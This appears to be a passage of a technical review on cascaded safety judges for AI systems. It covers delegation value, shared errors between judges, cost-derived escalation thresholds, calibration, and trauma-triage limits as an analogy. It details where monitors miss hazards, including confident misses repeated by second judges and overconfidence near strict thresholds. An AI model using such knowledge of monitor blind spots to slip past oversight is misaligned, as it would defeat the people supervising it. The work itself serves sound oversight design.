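The delegation value is the probability that the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability that the probe gives to it. If the probe puts the chance that an item is high-stakes at 0.3 and the expert puts it at 0.9, the delegation value is +0.6 when the item is high-stakes. When the item is low-stakes, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 and the expert gives it 0.1, so the delegation value is −0.6 and calling the expert makes the verdict worse.

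The correct label isn't available when a system is in use, so the system has to predict the delegation value, *v*. Pona and colleagues ran both tiers on 1,380 labelled examples and calculated *v* for each. They then trained a second probe on the same activations to predict *v*, using squared error as the loss. When an item arrives, the first probe scores its stakes and the second predicts the benefit of calling the expert. If that prediction exceeds a threshold, the expert's score replaces the first probe's. The researchers set the threshold on separate data, using a statistical test that limits the risk of exceeding the budget for expert calls.

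They tested the method on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets: Anthropic HH (online harm), MTSamples (clinical notes), MTS-Dialog (doctor-patient conversations) and ToolACE (models using software tools). With expert calls allowed on up to 35% of items, the method beat McKenzie and colleagues' uncertainty rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy.

The table shows where the two rules spent a smaller budget of 20%.

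| Dataset | Average delegation value | Share escalated by predicted value | Share escalated by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | +0.238 | 31.8% | 11.4% |
| MTS-Dialog | +0.140 | 31.5% | 11.3% |
| MTSamples | +0.102 | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| ToolACE | +0.093 | 7.5% | 35.3% |

Escalating by uncertainty sent the largest share of items to the expert from ToolACE, the dataset where the expert helped least on average. The new method concentrated its escalations on the two datasets where the expert helped most, although it was not given the dataset each item came from.

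Pona and colleagues also tried a second tier that was worse than the probe overall. At the same 35% budget, the gains were larger, with AUROC rising 4.4 points and accuracy 6.6. The uncertainty rule always uses its whole quota, but the new method stopped escalating at about 35% of items even when the budget allowed 80%, because further calls were not improving the results.

Two cases show how escalating by uncertainty can err in both directions. The first is an MRI report on an injured wrist, labelled low-stakes, which the probe correctly scored at 0.051. That score was close to the batch median, so the uncertainty rule ranked the report 24th of 128 items and escalated it. The expert was almost certain, wrongly, that the report was high-stakes, which made the delegation value −0.95. The second probe predicted a delegation value of −0.66, so the new method kept the first probe's correct verdict.

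In the other case, a user asked how best to damage someone's car, and the assistant explained how to puncture a tyre. The probe rated the conversation low-stakes with high confidence, while the expert rated it high-stakes with near-certainty, so the delegation value was close to its maximum of +1. The new method escalated the conversation, but the uncertainty rule ranked it 100th of 128 and left the mistake uncorrected.

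With the strong expert, the rank correlation between predicted and actual delegation values was only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The labels are also open to dispute, because they come from GPT-4o. For example, a reader might well agree with the expert, rather than the label, that a report of a torn ligament is high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues found substantial agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators, but if GPT-4o misses a hazard, the method is trained to treat an expert who notices it as wrong.

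The formula also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the expert would raise the probability of the correct label by 0.9 for a conversation about damaging a car and by 0.1 for one about releasing a toxin. With one expert call left, the method would escalate the car conversation. If missing the toxin conversation would do 1,000 times as much harm as missing the car one, escalating it would prevent about 111 times as much expected harm. A designer could multiply the predicted value by an estimate of the stakes, but these experiments optimised only accuracy and AUROC.

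Weighting by stakes also makes it more important to predict the benefit of escalation correctly, but severe hazards are rare, so there may be few examples to learn from. Even for ordinary safety errors, Lee and colleagues found so few cases in which only the large model was right that they generated paraphrases to enlarge their training set.

### When the second judge makes the same mistake

Escalation can help only if the second tier is right in cases where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* using JEV, the cheap judge from Li and colleagues' cascade. JEV and three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek applied the same written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

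The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in all, and checked how the language models had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of the errors. The pattern was weaker for Perplexity's Decider, another cheap judge. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, and the more expensive models repeated 79.8%.

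The other judges were also most likely to share JEV's errors when JEV was most confident. A cascade normally accepts those verdicts, and these results suggest that escalating them would seldom have corrected the errors. Cascades starting with JEV or the Decider often saved money, but with the three cheaper language models as the second tier, none beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. This held even when the researchers used the test answers to choose the threshold.

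Many of the errors were matters of taste. In one set, JEV rated as dull 12 replies that people had found at least somewhat interesting. In six of the seven sets, several people had rated each item, and they were unanimous on only 10 of the 72 confident errors. If a human label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to have made the same mistake, so disputed labels can exaggerate the overlap between judges' errors.

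The health results are harder to dismiss. On HealthBench, which tests chatbot replies to health questions, Rao and Callison-Burch examined 12 of JEV's confident errors, including 11 on which physicians had agreed unanimously. The language models repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, whereas about 10 would be expected if their errors were independent. They repeated the Decider's confident errors less often, in 16 of 36 verdicts, against about 9 expected. These samples are small, and none of the judges was a company's flagship model.

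The overlap was much smaller in Li and colleagues' JudgeBench results, where GPT-6 repeated only a fifth of JEV's errors. A stronger model can work out the answers to those questions, and the errors included less confident ones. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the written criteria and that a model could not work out by reasoning. Safety judgments often depend on a policy in the same way, so a second judge may repeat the first judge's errors even when it is much more capable.

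Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim, which also works for hazards accepted as safe. If the judges miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of hazards, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose there are 10,000 hazardous items, of which the first tier would miss 10% and the second 5%. The first tier misses 1,000. If the errors are independent, the second tier misses only 50 of those. If the errors overlap as much as possible, it misses 500, even though each tier's overall accuracy is the same in both cases.

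Real judges can be close to the bad end of this range. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.60, which made the three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. At that correlation, about 442 of the 10,000 hazards in the example would get past both tiers. The judges' majority vote was right on 68% of the pairs, while individually they averaged 71%.

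Using a different company's model is therefore not enough. Hossain and colleagues found that, on a general benchmark, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing open-weight models from different families lowered the correlation but had little effect on how many false claims both models accepted. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve.

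Mixing strong and weak judges looks more promising. On the general benchmark, the correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. At that level, about 96 of the 10,000 hazards would get past both tiers. On the safety pairs, adding five small judges to six leading ones raised majority-vote accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging a probe's scores with those of a weaker language-model monitor beat either alone, which suggests the two make different errors. Combinations like these suit a cascade, which usually pairs a small first tier with a large second one. However, JEV shows that a cheap judge of a different design can still share a stronger model's mistakes.

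### Choosing a second look for high-stakes items

Escalating the wound message may even do harm if the second tier would repeat the first tier's error, because an operator who sees two judges agree is likely to trust the verdict more.

A designer should therefore choose the second tier for how often it catches the first tier's misses, not just for its overall accuracy. Measuring this requires running both tiers on hazardous items with trustworthy labels and counting how many of the first tier's misses the second tier corrects. The designer should count the first tier's confident misses separately, because the second tier may be most likely to repeat those.

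A more accurate second review may need different information as well as a larger model. A nurse could ask the patient when the red streaks appeared. A judge with a written policy could apply a rule that fever with a spreading rash always needs urgent care. If the first tier overlooked the symptoms because of the word "minor", a second judge could receive a list of the symptoms without the patient's description of the wound. None of the studies discussed here tested these changes on high-stakes items that a first tier had confidently misjudged.

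When no available evaluator is reliable enough for a certain kind of item, the operator can stop treating "safe" as the default for it, for example by advising everyone who reports a fever after an injury to seek care, or by refusing all requests for a certain laboratory procedure. This prevents misses without requiring more accurate judgments, but some people will be sent for care they don't need, and others will have harmless requests refused.

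## Deriving an escalation threshold from the costs of error

An operator who can estimate the harm from a wrong verdict and the cost of a second opinion can calculate how confident the first tier must be for its verdict to stand without escalation. The calculation is simple, but estimating the inputs is hard, especially for severe harms, where the right decision can depend on whether a judge is correct 99% or 99.9% of the time.

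### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the first tier's verdict on an item is right, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong verdict, and *c* the cost of escalating one item. Suppose for now that the second tier never errs. Accepting the verdict has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, while escalating always costs *c*. Escalation is therefore the better choice when:

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

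The escalation threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that only this threshold minimises expected cost for a perfectly calibrated model, then test whether language models behave this way.

Only the ratio of *L* to *c* matters, so they can be measured in any shared unit, such as dollars or minutes. At a ratio of 4, the first tier needs 75% confidence for its verdict to stand. This threshold rises to 95% at a ratio of 20 and 99.9% at a ratio of 1,000. If the loss from an error is less than the cost of a second opinion, escalation is never worthwhile.

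The formula also gives the loss ratio for which a given threshold is right. The threshold of 0.9 in Li and colleagues' cascade would be right for a ratio of 10. If the true ratio were 1,000, a verdict at 95% confidence would carry an expected loss of 50*c*, and the cascade would accept it to save *c*.

In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow analysed the option of declining to classify an item, for machines that read scanned business documents, as Zellinger and colleagues recount. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two labels, with the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of declining set to *c*. The classifier assigns the positive label if its probability is above 1 − *c*, assigns the negative label if that probability is below *c*, and declines in between. If *c* is 0.2, any probability above 0.8 leads to the positive label, whether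 it is 0.88 or 0.96, so a first tier's confidence has to be accurate mainly around the threshold.

Unequal errors are the subject of Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan's rule chooses the label with the lowest expected cost, even if another label is more probable. A bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, for example. If there is no second tier and correct verdicts cost nothing, the rule treats an item as hazardous when the probability of a hazard exceeds:

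*F*/(*F* + *M*)

Here *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If a miss is 100 times as costly, the cut-off is about 1%.

### A separate threshold for each verdict

"Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts need different confidence thresholds because a miss (a wrong "safe" verdict) costs more than a false alarm (a wrong "unsafe" verdict). Suppose a miss costs 500*c* and a false alarm 5*c*, where *c* is the cost of escalating. To avoid escalation, a "safe" verdict then needs 99.8% confidence (1 − 1/500), while an "unsafe" verdict needs only 80% (1 − 1/5).

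This can mean escalating the more confident of two verdicts. Accepting a "safe" verdict at 99% confidence has an expected loss of 5*c*, so it should go to the second tier. Accepting an "unsafe" verdict at 85% has an expected loss of 0.75*c*, so it should stand.

The cascade should accept items whose probability of being hazardous is below 0.2%, block those above 80%, and escalate everything in between. Without a second tier, the cut-off between accepting and blocking would be about 1%, so the escalation band extends less than one percentage point below that cut-off and about 79 points above it. Setting an equal margin on each side of the cut-off can't reproduce this band.

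Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, applied unequal error costs to river monitoring. Their classifier used weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River would exceed 18°C on a given day, which can harm salmon. For illustration, they assumed that missing a warm day cost as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If the reviewer is always right, a "no heat stress" verdict needs 99% confidence to skip review, and a "heat stress" verdict needs 66.7%.

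A single threshold for both verdicts would be wrong for at least one of them. With a 99% threshold, a "heat stress" verdict with 90% confidence would go to an expert, using one review to avoid an expected loss equal to 0.3 reviews. With a 66.7% threshold, a "no heat stress" verdict with 90% confidence would skip expert review, despite an expected loss equal to 10 reviews.

The table gives results for 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, assuming a perfect reviewer. The first cost is calculated from the saving that Yu and colleagues report.

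| Policy | Days reviewed | Average cost per day, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |
| Classifier alone, with its cut-off adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Review based on a learned estimate of error risk | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Review based on the classifier's confidence (Chow's rule) | 31.0% | 0.416 |

Adjusting the classifier's cut-off achieved most of the saving without any reviews, so an operator with no second tier can still gain much by taking the costs of error into account.

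The learned estimate combined the classifier's confidence with other signals, such as disagreement between models and how unusual the day's data were. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but the policy based on it cost more. Applying the 99% threshold meant identifying cases with an error risk of around 1%, but the estimate was trained on only 1,195 examples, about 98 of them errors. The comparison mainly tests ways to estimate risk and doesn't isolate the benefit of having two thresholds.

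### When the second tier can also be wrong

The value of escalation is now the loss from an error multiplied by the difference between the tiers' error rates on the item, *e*₁ and *e*₂. Escalation pays when this exceeds its cost:

*L*(*e*₁ − *e*₂) > *c*

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the equivalent rule for classifier cascades, which is to call the second model when the gain in the probability of a correct answer exceeds the cost of the call.

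Suppose the first tier has a 1% chance of being wrong and the second a 0.4% chance. If *L* is 1,000*c*, escalation reduces the expected loss by 6*c* at a cost of *c*, so it is worthwhile. If *L* is 20*c*, escalation reduces the expected loss by only 0.12*c*, and the first verdict should stand. The break-even value of *L* is about 167*c*, compared with 100*c* for a perfect second tier.

The threshold on the first tier's confidence becomes 1 − *e*₂ − *c*/*L*. At a loss ratio of 1,000, a second tier with an error rate *e*₂ of 0.4% lowers the threshold from 99.9% to 99.5%. Since *e*₂ varies from item to item, a single threshold is enough only in special cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that ranking items by the first model's true chance of being right is optimal if the second model is equally reliable on all of them. The ranking can fail if the second model is a specialist. For example,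 a judge trained on computer security might correct many doubtful verdicts on code but make doubtful verdicts on medicine worse.

A confidence score can predict the first tier's errors well and still be a poor guide to escalation. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found this with simulated scores. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model to a two-model cascade raised accuracy on four of five benchmarks. When equally predictive scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, the gains disappeared, because the cascade escalated many items that the later models also got wrong. With real scores, allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons.

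Splitting the loss by direction changes the answer again. Suppose the first tier calls an item safe, and the item has a probability *h* of being hazardous. The second tier would miss a fraction *m* of hazards like it and raise false alarms on a fraction *f* of similar harmless items. Escalation pays when the misses it prevents outweigh its cost and the false alarms it adds:

*h*(1 − *m*)*M* > *c* + (1 − *h*)*fF*

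If *h* is 1%, *m* is 40% and *f* is 2%, and a miss still costs 500*c* and a false alarm 5*c*, escalation prevents an expected loss of 3*c* and costs about 1.1*c*, including the extra false alarms. Escalation is therefore worthwhile, even though the second tier is wrong on 2.4% of these items and the first on only 1%. A designer who compared total error rates, without separating misses from false alarms, would decide not to escalate.

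Human reviewers make mistakes too. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, reviews improved overall accuracy only if the reviewer was right more often than the classifier on the days sent for review, which required the reviewer to be right about 93% of the time. With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, a rule that assumed a perfect reviewer had a daily cost equivalent to 1.994 reviews. Allowing for the reviewer's errors reduced this to 1.563, still far more than the 0.596 from adjusting the classifier's cut-off without any review. The simulated reviewer was equally accurate on every case, whereas real reviewers may do worse on difficult cases or when tired.

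### Overconfidence and thresholds close to 100%

All these thresholds refer to the true probability that a verdict is right. If a judge overstates that probability by *μ*, a cascade with threshold *τ* accepts verdicts whose true probability is as low as *τ* − *μ*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. An overconfident judge keeps too many verdicts, and an underconfident one escalates too many.

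The same bias does far more damage when the threshold is close to 100%. If the second tier is perfect, the cascade should never accept an expected loss above *c*, but overconfidence of *μ* makes it accept expected losses of up to *c* + *μL*. The table shows the effect of a bias of two percentage points, along with the smallest error-free sample needed to establish, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among accepted verdicts is no higher than the threshold allows.

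| Loss ratio | Intended threshold | Actual threshold | Largest expected loss accepted | Error-free sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 73% | 1.08*c* | 9 |
| 20 | 95% | 93% | 1.4*c* | 45 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 21*c* | 2,302 |

The bias hardly matters at a loss ratio of 4, but at 1,000 it raises the error rate that the threshold allows from 1 in 1,000 verdicts to 21 in 1,000. A constant bias is a simplification, because stated confidence can't exceed 100%, but the same problem arises when a judge states 99.9% confidence in verdicts that are right 97.9% of the time.

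*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) gives the formula for the sample sizes. To show that an error rate is at most *α*, with a probability *δ* of wrongly approving a higher rate, an error-free sample must contain at least log *δ* / log(1 − *α*) items, rounded up. Near 100% confidence, errors are so rare that a modest sample will often contain none, even if the true rate is several times too high. If the sample contains one error, showing a rate of at most 0.1% takes about 3,900 items instead of 2,302.

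The labels also have to be accurate enough. If annotators mislabel 1% of the sample, they will make ten times as many errors as a 99.9% threshold allows.

Even a large, correctly labelled sample measures only the average error rate of the accepted verdicts. Suppose a cascade accepts 9,900 verdicts with an error rate of 0.01% and 100 with an error rate of 5%. The average is 0.06%, which is below 0.1%. But at a loss ratio of 1,000, each of those 100 verdicts has an expected loss of 50*c* and should have gone to the second tier.

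Messoudi and Mansar tested what happens when designers treat stated probabilities as accurate. Their systems had no second tier, so each either took the useful action, such as allowing a message, or fell back on the cautious one, such as blocking it. The designer set a limit on the share of allowed items that could be harmful. If the stated probabilities of harm were calibrated, allowing only items rated below 5% would satisfy a 5% limit.

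Across six datasets on moderation, safety and document filtering, thresholds set this way exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings with a measurable result. Under the strictest limit, 5%, which is still far above 0.1%, they exceeded it in 68%. One method that tested thresholds statistically on separate labelled data exceeded the limit in only 7.8% of the settings where it approved a threshold. But at the 5% limit, it approved one for just 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. The other 37 would have had to use the cautious action on every item.

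Calibration also varies between tasks. With a 15% limit on the harmful share of the messages it allowed, the cheap judge JEV let through too few messages on one moderation dataset, where the share was 3.3%, and too many on another, where it was 20.8%.

Such differences can arise when the proportion of hazardous items changes, and Elkan derives a correction for this. It assumes that hazardous and harmless items each look the same in both settings. Suppose half the items in a test set are hazardous, and a judge calibrated on that set gives an item a 10% chance of being hazardous. If only 1% of items in real use are hazardous, the corrected probability is about 0.1%. The judge's confidence that the item is safe rises from 90% to 99.9%, enough to pass the 99.8% threshold in the earlier example. If a wave of attacks made hazardous items more common than in the test set, the correction would instead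 raise the probability that an item is hazardous.

Recalibration helps with other biases. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that all six general-purpose language models it tested as content moderators were overconfident. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single number reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But the models also erred in different directions. One flagged 85% of harmless content, while another missed 54% of harmful content. A single rescaling treats "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts alike, so it can't fully correct a model that is overconfident in only one of them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class when the probabilities are unreliable. For scores that are too extreme but rank items correctly, Elkan suggests finding the best cut-off by trial on labelled data.

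### Sending doubtful items straight to a person

Some items can't be settled by either the first tier or the second. In a cascade that ends with a person, running the second tier on those items wastes money. Zellinger and colleagues tested a remedy called early abstention. Each tier except the last has two confidence thresholds. The tier answers if its confidence is above the upper threshold, passes the item on if its confidence is between the two, and stops the whole cascade and abstains if its confidence is below the lower one. The last tier has only a threshold for abstaining.

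Suppose a second-tier judgment costs *c*, a person's judgment costs 20*c*, and the second tier would abstain on 96% of items like the one in question. Trying the second tier first has an expected cost of *c* + 0.96 × 20*c*, or 20.2*c*, before counting its errors, so going straight to the person costs less. If the second tier would abstain only half the time, trying it first would cost 11*c* plus the expected loss from its errors, and would usually be worthwhile.

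Zellinger and colleagues chose the thresholds to minimise a total loss, in which each error counted as 1 and abstentions and computing costs had adjustable weights. They tested 16 two-model cascades, each with and without early abstention, on six benchmarks covering maths, medical and general questions, truthfulness and summarising. On average, early abstention reduced the total loss by 2.2%, computing costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, but raised the share of unanswered items by 4.1 percentage points. It increased the total loss on one benchmark, TriviaQA. The benefit was greatest when computing costs mattered and the penalty for abstaining was low.

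Early abstention applies only to items with low confidence, so it does nothing for a hazard that the first tier confidently calls safe.

### Can anyone put a price on a miss?

The formulas require a figure for *L*, and many people would object to pricing an injury or a death. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary and can include wasted time or the severity of an illness. Even without a price, somebody has to decide how many needless reviews are worth doing to prevent one injury.

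Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of an error as what the organisation using a model would pay to avoid it. They estimate this price for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. Assuming an average payout of $500,000 and estimating that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim, they arrive at $333 per error. If a second opinion cost $1, the threshold would be 99.7%.

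This estimate covers what errors cost the provider in lawsuits but leaves out harm to patients who never sue. A threshold based on it would therefore be too low for anyone who cares about those patients. The method is sound only if the estimate counts the harm to everyone the error affects.

Costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known set of loan data that assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one. The bank's cash position is the same in both cases, because it hasn't lent any money. The profit from a good customer should count only as a benefit of approving the loan, and counting it again as a cost of rejection distorts the total. The designer of a safety system could make the same mistake by counting an answer's usefulness both as a benefit of allowing the answer and as a cost of blocking it.

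A rough estimate of the price of an error is often good enough. If a review costs $1, an error price of $1,000 gives a confidence threshold of 99.9%, and a price of $10,000 gives 99.99%. An item at 95% confidence should be escalated in both cases. Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best choice for a range of prices, since it often stays the same across much of the range.

Operators who refuse to put a price on an error can set a limit on errors instead. Zellinger and Thomson show that, under certain mathematical conditions, minimising cost subject to an error limit gives the same result as minimising total loss at some price per error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids prices by limiting how often a classifier may decline to decide. A limit may be easier to agree on and to audit, but it still implies a price. Lowering a permitted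 miss rate from 5% to 1% usually requires more escalations. Dividing the cost of those extra escalations by the number of misses they prevent gives the price the operator is in effect willing to pay to avoid one miss.

### Do very large losses send everything upward?

If a miss could cost a million times as much as a review and the second tier is perfect, the threshold for a "safe" verdict is 99.9999%. By the same formula, verifying it would take an error-free sample of about 2.3 million items. In practice, no first tier could meet that standard, so the cascade would escalate every "safe" verdict and save little money.

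Sometimes it is better to use the large model alone. Zellinger and Thomson compared cascades with their own second model working alone on difficult maths problems. If speed didn't matter, the large model alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. If each minute of delay cost $10, that threshold rose to $1,000. One cascade stayed ahead at error costs of up to $10,000, because its first model was unusually good at recognising its own mistakes. The test used 2025 models and only 250 questions, but it shows that a cascade can cost more overall than the large model alone, even when errors are fairly cheap.

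In other cases, the objection leaves out the second tier's errors. As *L* grows, the threshold approaches 1 − *e*₂, not 100%. Where the second tier is no more reliable than the first, even an enormous loss doesn't justify using it. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of a second tier worth using on nearly everything. On a set of rated essays, their most accurate cascade sent 98.5% of the pairs to Gemini 3.1 Pro and was exactly as accurate as that model alone.

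Large losses also apply only to some verdicts. When Yu and colleagues raised the loss from a missed heat-stress day from the equivalent of 1 review to 500, the share of days sent for review rose from 1.7% and levelled off at 44.0%. The loss from a false alarm stayed the same, so the threshold for reviewing "heat stress" verdicts did too. About 45% of the test days had no heat stress, which suggests that the system was by then sending nearly every "no heat stress" verdict for review.

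A moderation service would find this harder, because nearly all its traffic is harmless and nearly all its verdicts are "safe". It would have to apply the largest losses only to items that could cause them. If each subject has its own value of *L*, the service can escalate questions about laboratory methods and leave poems to the first tier.

Yu and colleagues show that if there are still too many items for the reviewers, a fixed number of reviews does the most good when it goes to the items with the largest expected saving. With a perfect reviewer, a 0.5% chance of a miss costing 1,000*c* takes priority over a 40% chance of a false alarm costing 5*c*, because the expected savings are 4*c* and *c*.

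## The limits trauma care sets on under-triage and over-triage

Trauma surgeons set limits on triage errors instead of assigning a weight to each kind. The American College of Surgeons, which verifies US trauma centres against its own standards, has published one percentage limit on how often severely injured patients get too little care and another on how often mildly injured patients get too much. Designers of AI oversight lack an official view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The two trauma limits seem to offer one, but whether they do depends on what each percentage measures.

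### Two decisions about an injured patient

The first decision is field triage, in which the ambulance crew decides whether to take a patient to the nearest hospital or travel further to a trauma centre. A Level I centre, usually a university hospital, can treat every kind of injury. A Level III centre treats mild and moderate injuries and transfers patients who need more care than it can offer. The second decision is whether the hospital should activate, or call out, its trauma team. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires a surgeon at a Level I or II centre to reach the bedside within 15 minutes of the patient's arrival in at least 80% of full activations. Hospitals can also define lower levels of activation for less alarming cases.

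In cascade terms, the crew is the first tier and the trauma centre or its team is the second. But the crew must escalate on signs of danger, not only on doubt. Japan's fire agency, the FDMA, has reproduced the triage scheme from the College's 2006 manual. The crew first checks vital signs and consciousness, then looks for injuries such as a stab wound to the chest or a fractured pelvis. Next it considers how the accident happened (a fall of more than 20 feet, for example), and finally whether the patient is elderly, pregnant or at unusual risk of bleeding. A crew that feels sure the patient is fine still has to follow these steps. The scheme ends with the instruction "When in doubt, transport to a trauma center."

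Researchers can judge whether these decisions were right only after doctors know the full extent of the injuries. They usually use the Injury Severity Score. A coder grades every injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable), takes the worst injury in each of the three most badly injured regions of the body, and adds the squares of the three grades. The maximum score is 75, and a score above 15 usually counts as severe injury. One grade 4 injury scores 16 and counts as severe, as do two grade 3 injuries in different regions, which score 18. A single grade 3 injury, such as a broken thigh bone, scores 9 and doesn't count as severe.

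The score measures how severe the injuries are, which is not quite the same as whether the patient needs a trauma team. Kang, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, studied 2,438 patients whom ambulances took to a South Korean trauma centre. A penetrating wound to the torso did not make a score above 15 more likely, but it raised the odds of surgery within 24 hours about sevenfold. A patient with a stab wound and a score of 9 may need surgery at once and still be counted as over-triaged.

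### The College's numbers

The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) set a goal of less than 5% under-triage, counting patients with a score of 16 or more who go to a hospital that isn't a trauma centre. If a region instead counts only the patients who die of potentially preventable causes after going to such a hospital, the target is 1% or less. The manual's acceptable range for over-triage is 25% to 35% of the patients taken to the trauma centre.

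The 2006 chapter that the FDMA reproduces has the same two figures for under-triage but accepts over-triage of 25% to 50%. Some later papers quote other numbers for 2006, but in the text itself only the ceiling on over-triage changed, falling from 50% to 35%. The ranges also have a lower limit, presumably because a system that almost never over-triages is likely to be missing severe injuries. HealthManagement (2010) describes the older range as the over-triage associated with 5% under-triage.

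Both editions explain why they tolerate over-triage in nearly the same words. Under-triage can delay treatment and so lead to preventable death or disability, while over-triage does the patient little medical harm and mainly burdens the trauma centre with cost and routine work. The College makes an exception for disasters, when over-triage can endanger patients. The difference in harm is a reason to give priority to avoiding under-triage, but it doesn't establish how much priority, and neither edition's chapter on field triage shows a calculation behind the percentages.

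The current manual no longer relies on these limits. It dates from 2022, and the Pennsylvania Trauma Systems Foundation (2026), which accredits that state's trauma centres, still treats it as the latest edition. The American College of Surgeons' *ACS Committee on Trauma Releases New Standards for Care* (2022) reports that the new edition simplified the standards, cutting their number from 387 to 110. Centres must still review their rates of over- and under-triage, but the standard that requires this sets no number. The College's *2022 Standards Q&A* addresses whether old requirements, such as the one on under-triage, still apply. It says that the new edition stands alone and that centres should flag both kinds of error for review. Researchers still use 5% and 35% as benchmarks.

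Studies don't always apply these limits with the definitions the College intended. For over-triage, the American College of Surgeons gave the example of counting a patient as needing the trauma centre if the patient died, stayed in hospital for more than 48 hours, entered intensive care or had an operation. The patient with the broken thigh bone would normally count as needing the trauma centre under those criteria, but not under a definition that requires a score above 15. Studies that use the score will therefore tend to find more over-triage than they would using the College's example, but they compare the result with the same 35% limit.

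### What the percentages are percentages of

Suppose ambulances pick up 1,000 injured patients, 100 of them severely injured, and take 95 of the severe ones to the trauma centre. Under-triage is 5%. The College defines over-triage as the share of arrivals with mild injuries, so a rate of 35% means the centre receives 51 mild patients alongside the 95 severe ones. Some researchers define it as the share of all mild patients who are taken to the centre. Under that definition, a rate of 35% means the centre receives 315 mild patients, about six times as many, and they make up 77% of arrivals.

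The College's version is also much harder to meet when severe injuries are rare. In this example, the crews can send only 51 of the 900 mild patients to the centre, so they must keep back 94% of them. If half of the 1,000 patients were severely injured, 475 of them would reach the centre, and the crews could send 255 of the 500 mild patients and stay within the 35% limit, so they would need to keep back only 49%. Hazards in AI traffic are often rarer than 1 in 10. With 100 hazards among 10,000 items, the same limits would allow 51 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless items, or about 0.5%.

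Under-triage has the same ambiguity. Kang and colleagues report 20.0% under-triage and 48.6% over-triage for patients judged by vital signs, visible injuries and the type of accident. The table shows their results with each denominator, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Error | Number of patients | Share of those the criteria sorted the same way | Share of those with the same true severity |
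|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injury, no criterion met | 256 | 20.0% of 1,277 who met no criterion | 30.0% of 853 severe patients |
| Mild injury, at least one criterion met | 564 | 48.6% of 1,161 who met a criterion | 35.6% of 1,585 mild patients |

A reader who wants to know how likely the criteria are to miss a severe injury needs the 30%, not the 20%.

The gap can be far wider in the Cribari matrix, the calculation that many hospitals use for team activations. The matrix is named after Chris Cribari, one of the editors of the 2014 manual, and sorts patients by the response they got and whether they turned out to have major injuries. Here is the matrix for the 1,000 patients above, as if they had all come to one hospital.

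| | Mild injury | Major injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 51 | 95 | 146 |
| Smaller team | 149 | 4 | 153 |
| No team | 700 | 1 | 701 |

Over-triage is the share of patients in the top row who had mild injuries, 51 out of 146, or 35%. Under-triage is the share of patients in the lower two rows who had major injuries, 5 out of 854, or 0.6%. A patient with major injuries who got the smaller team counts as a miss, just like one who got no team.

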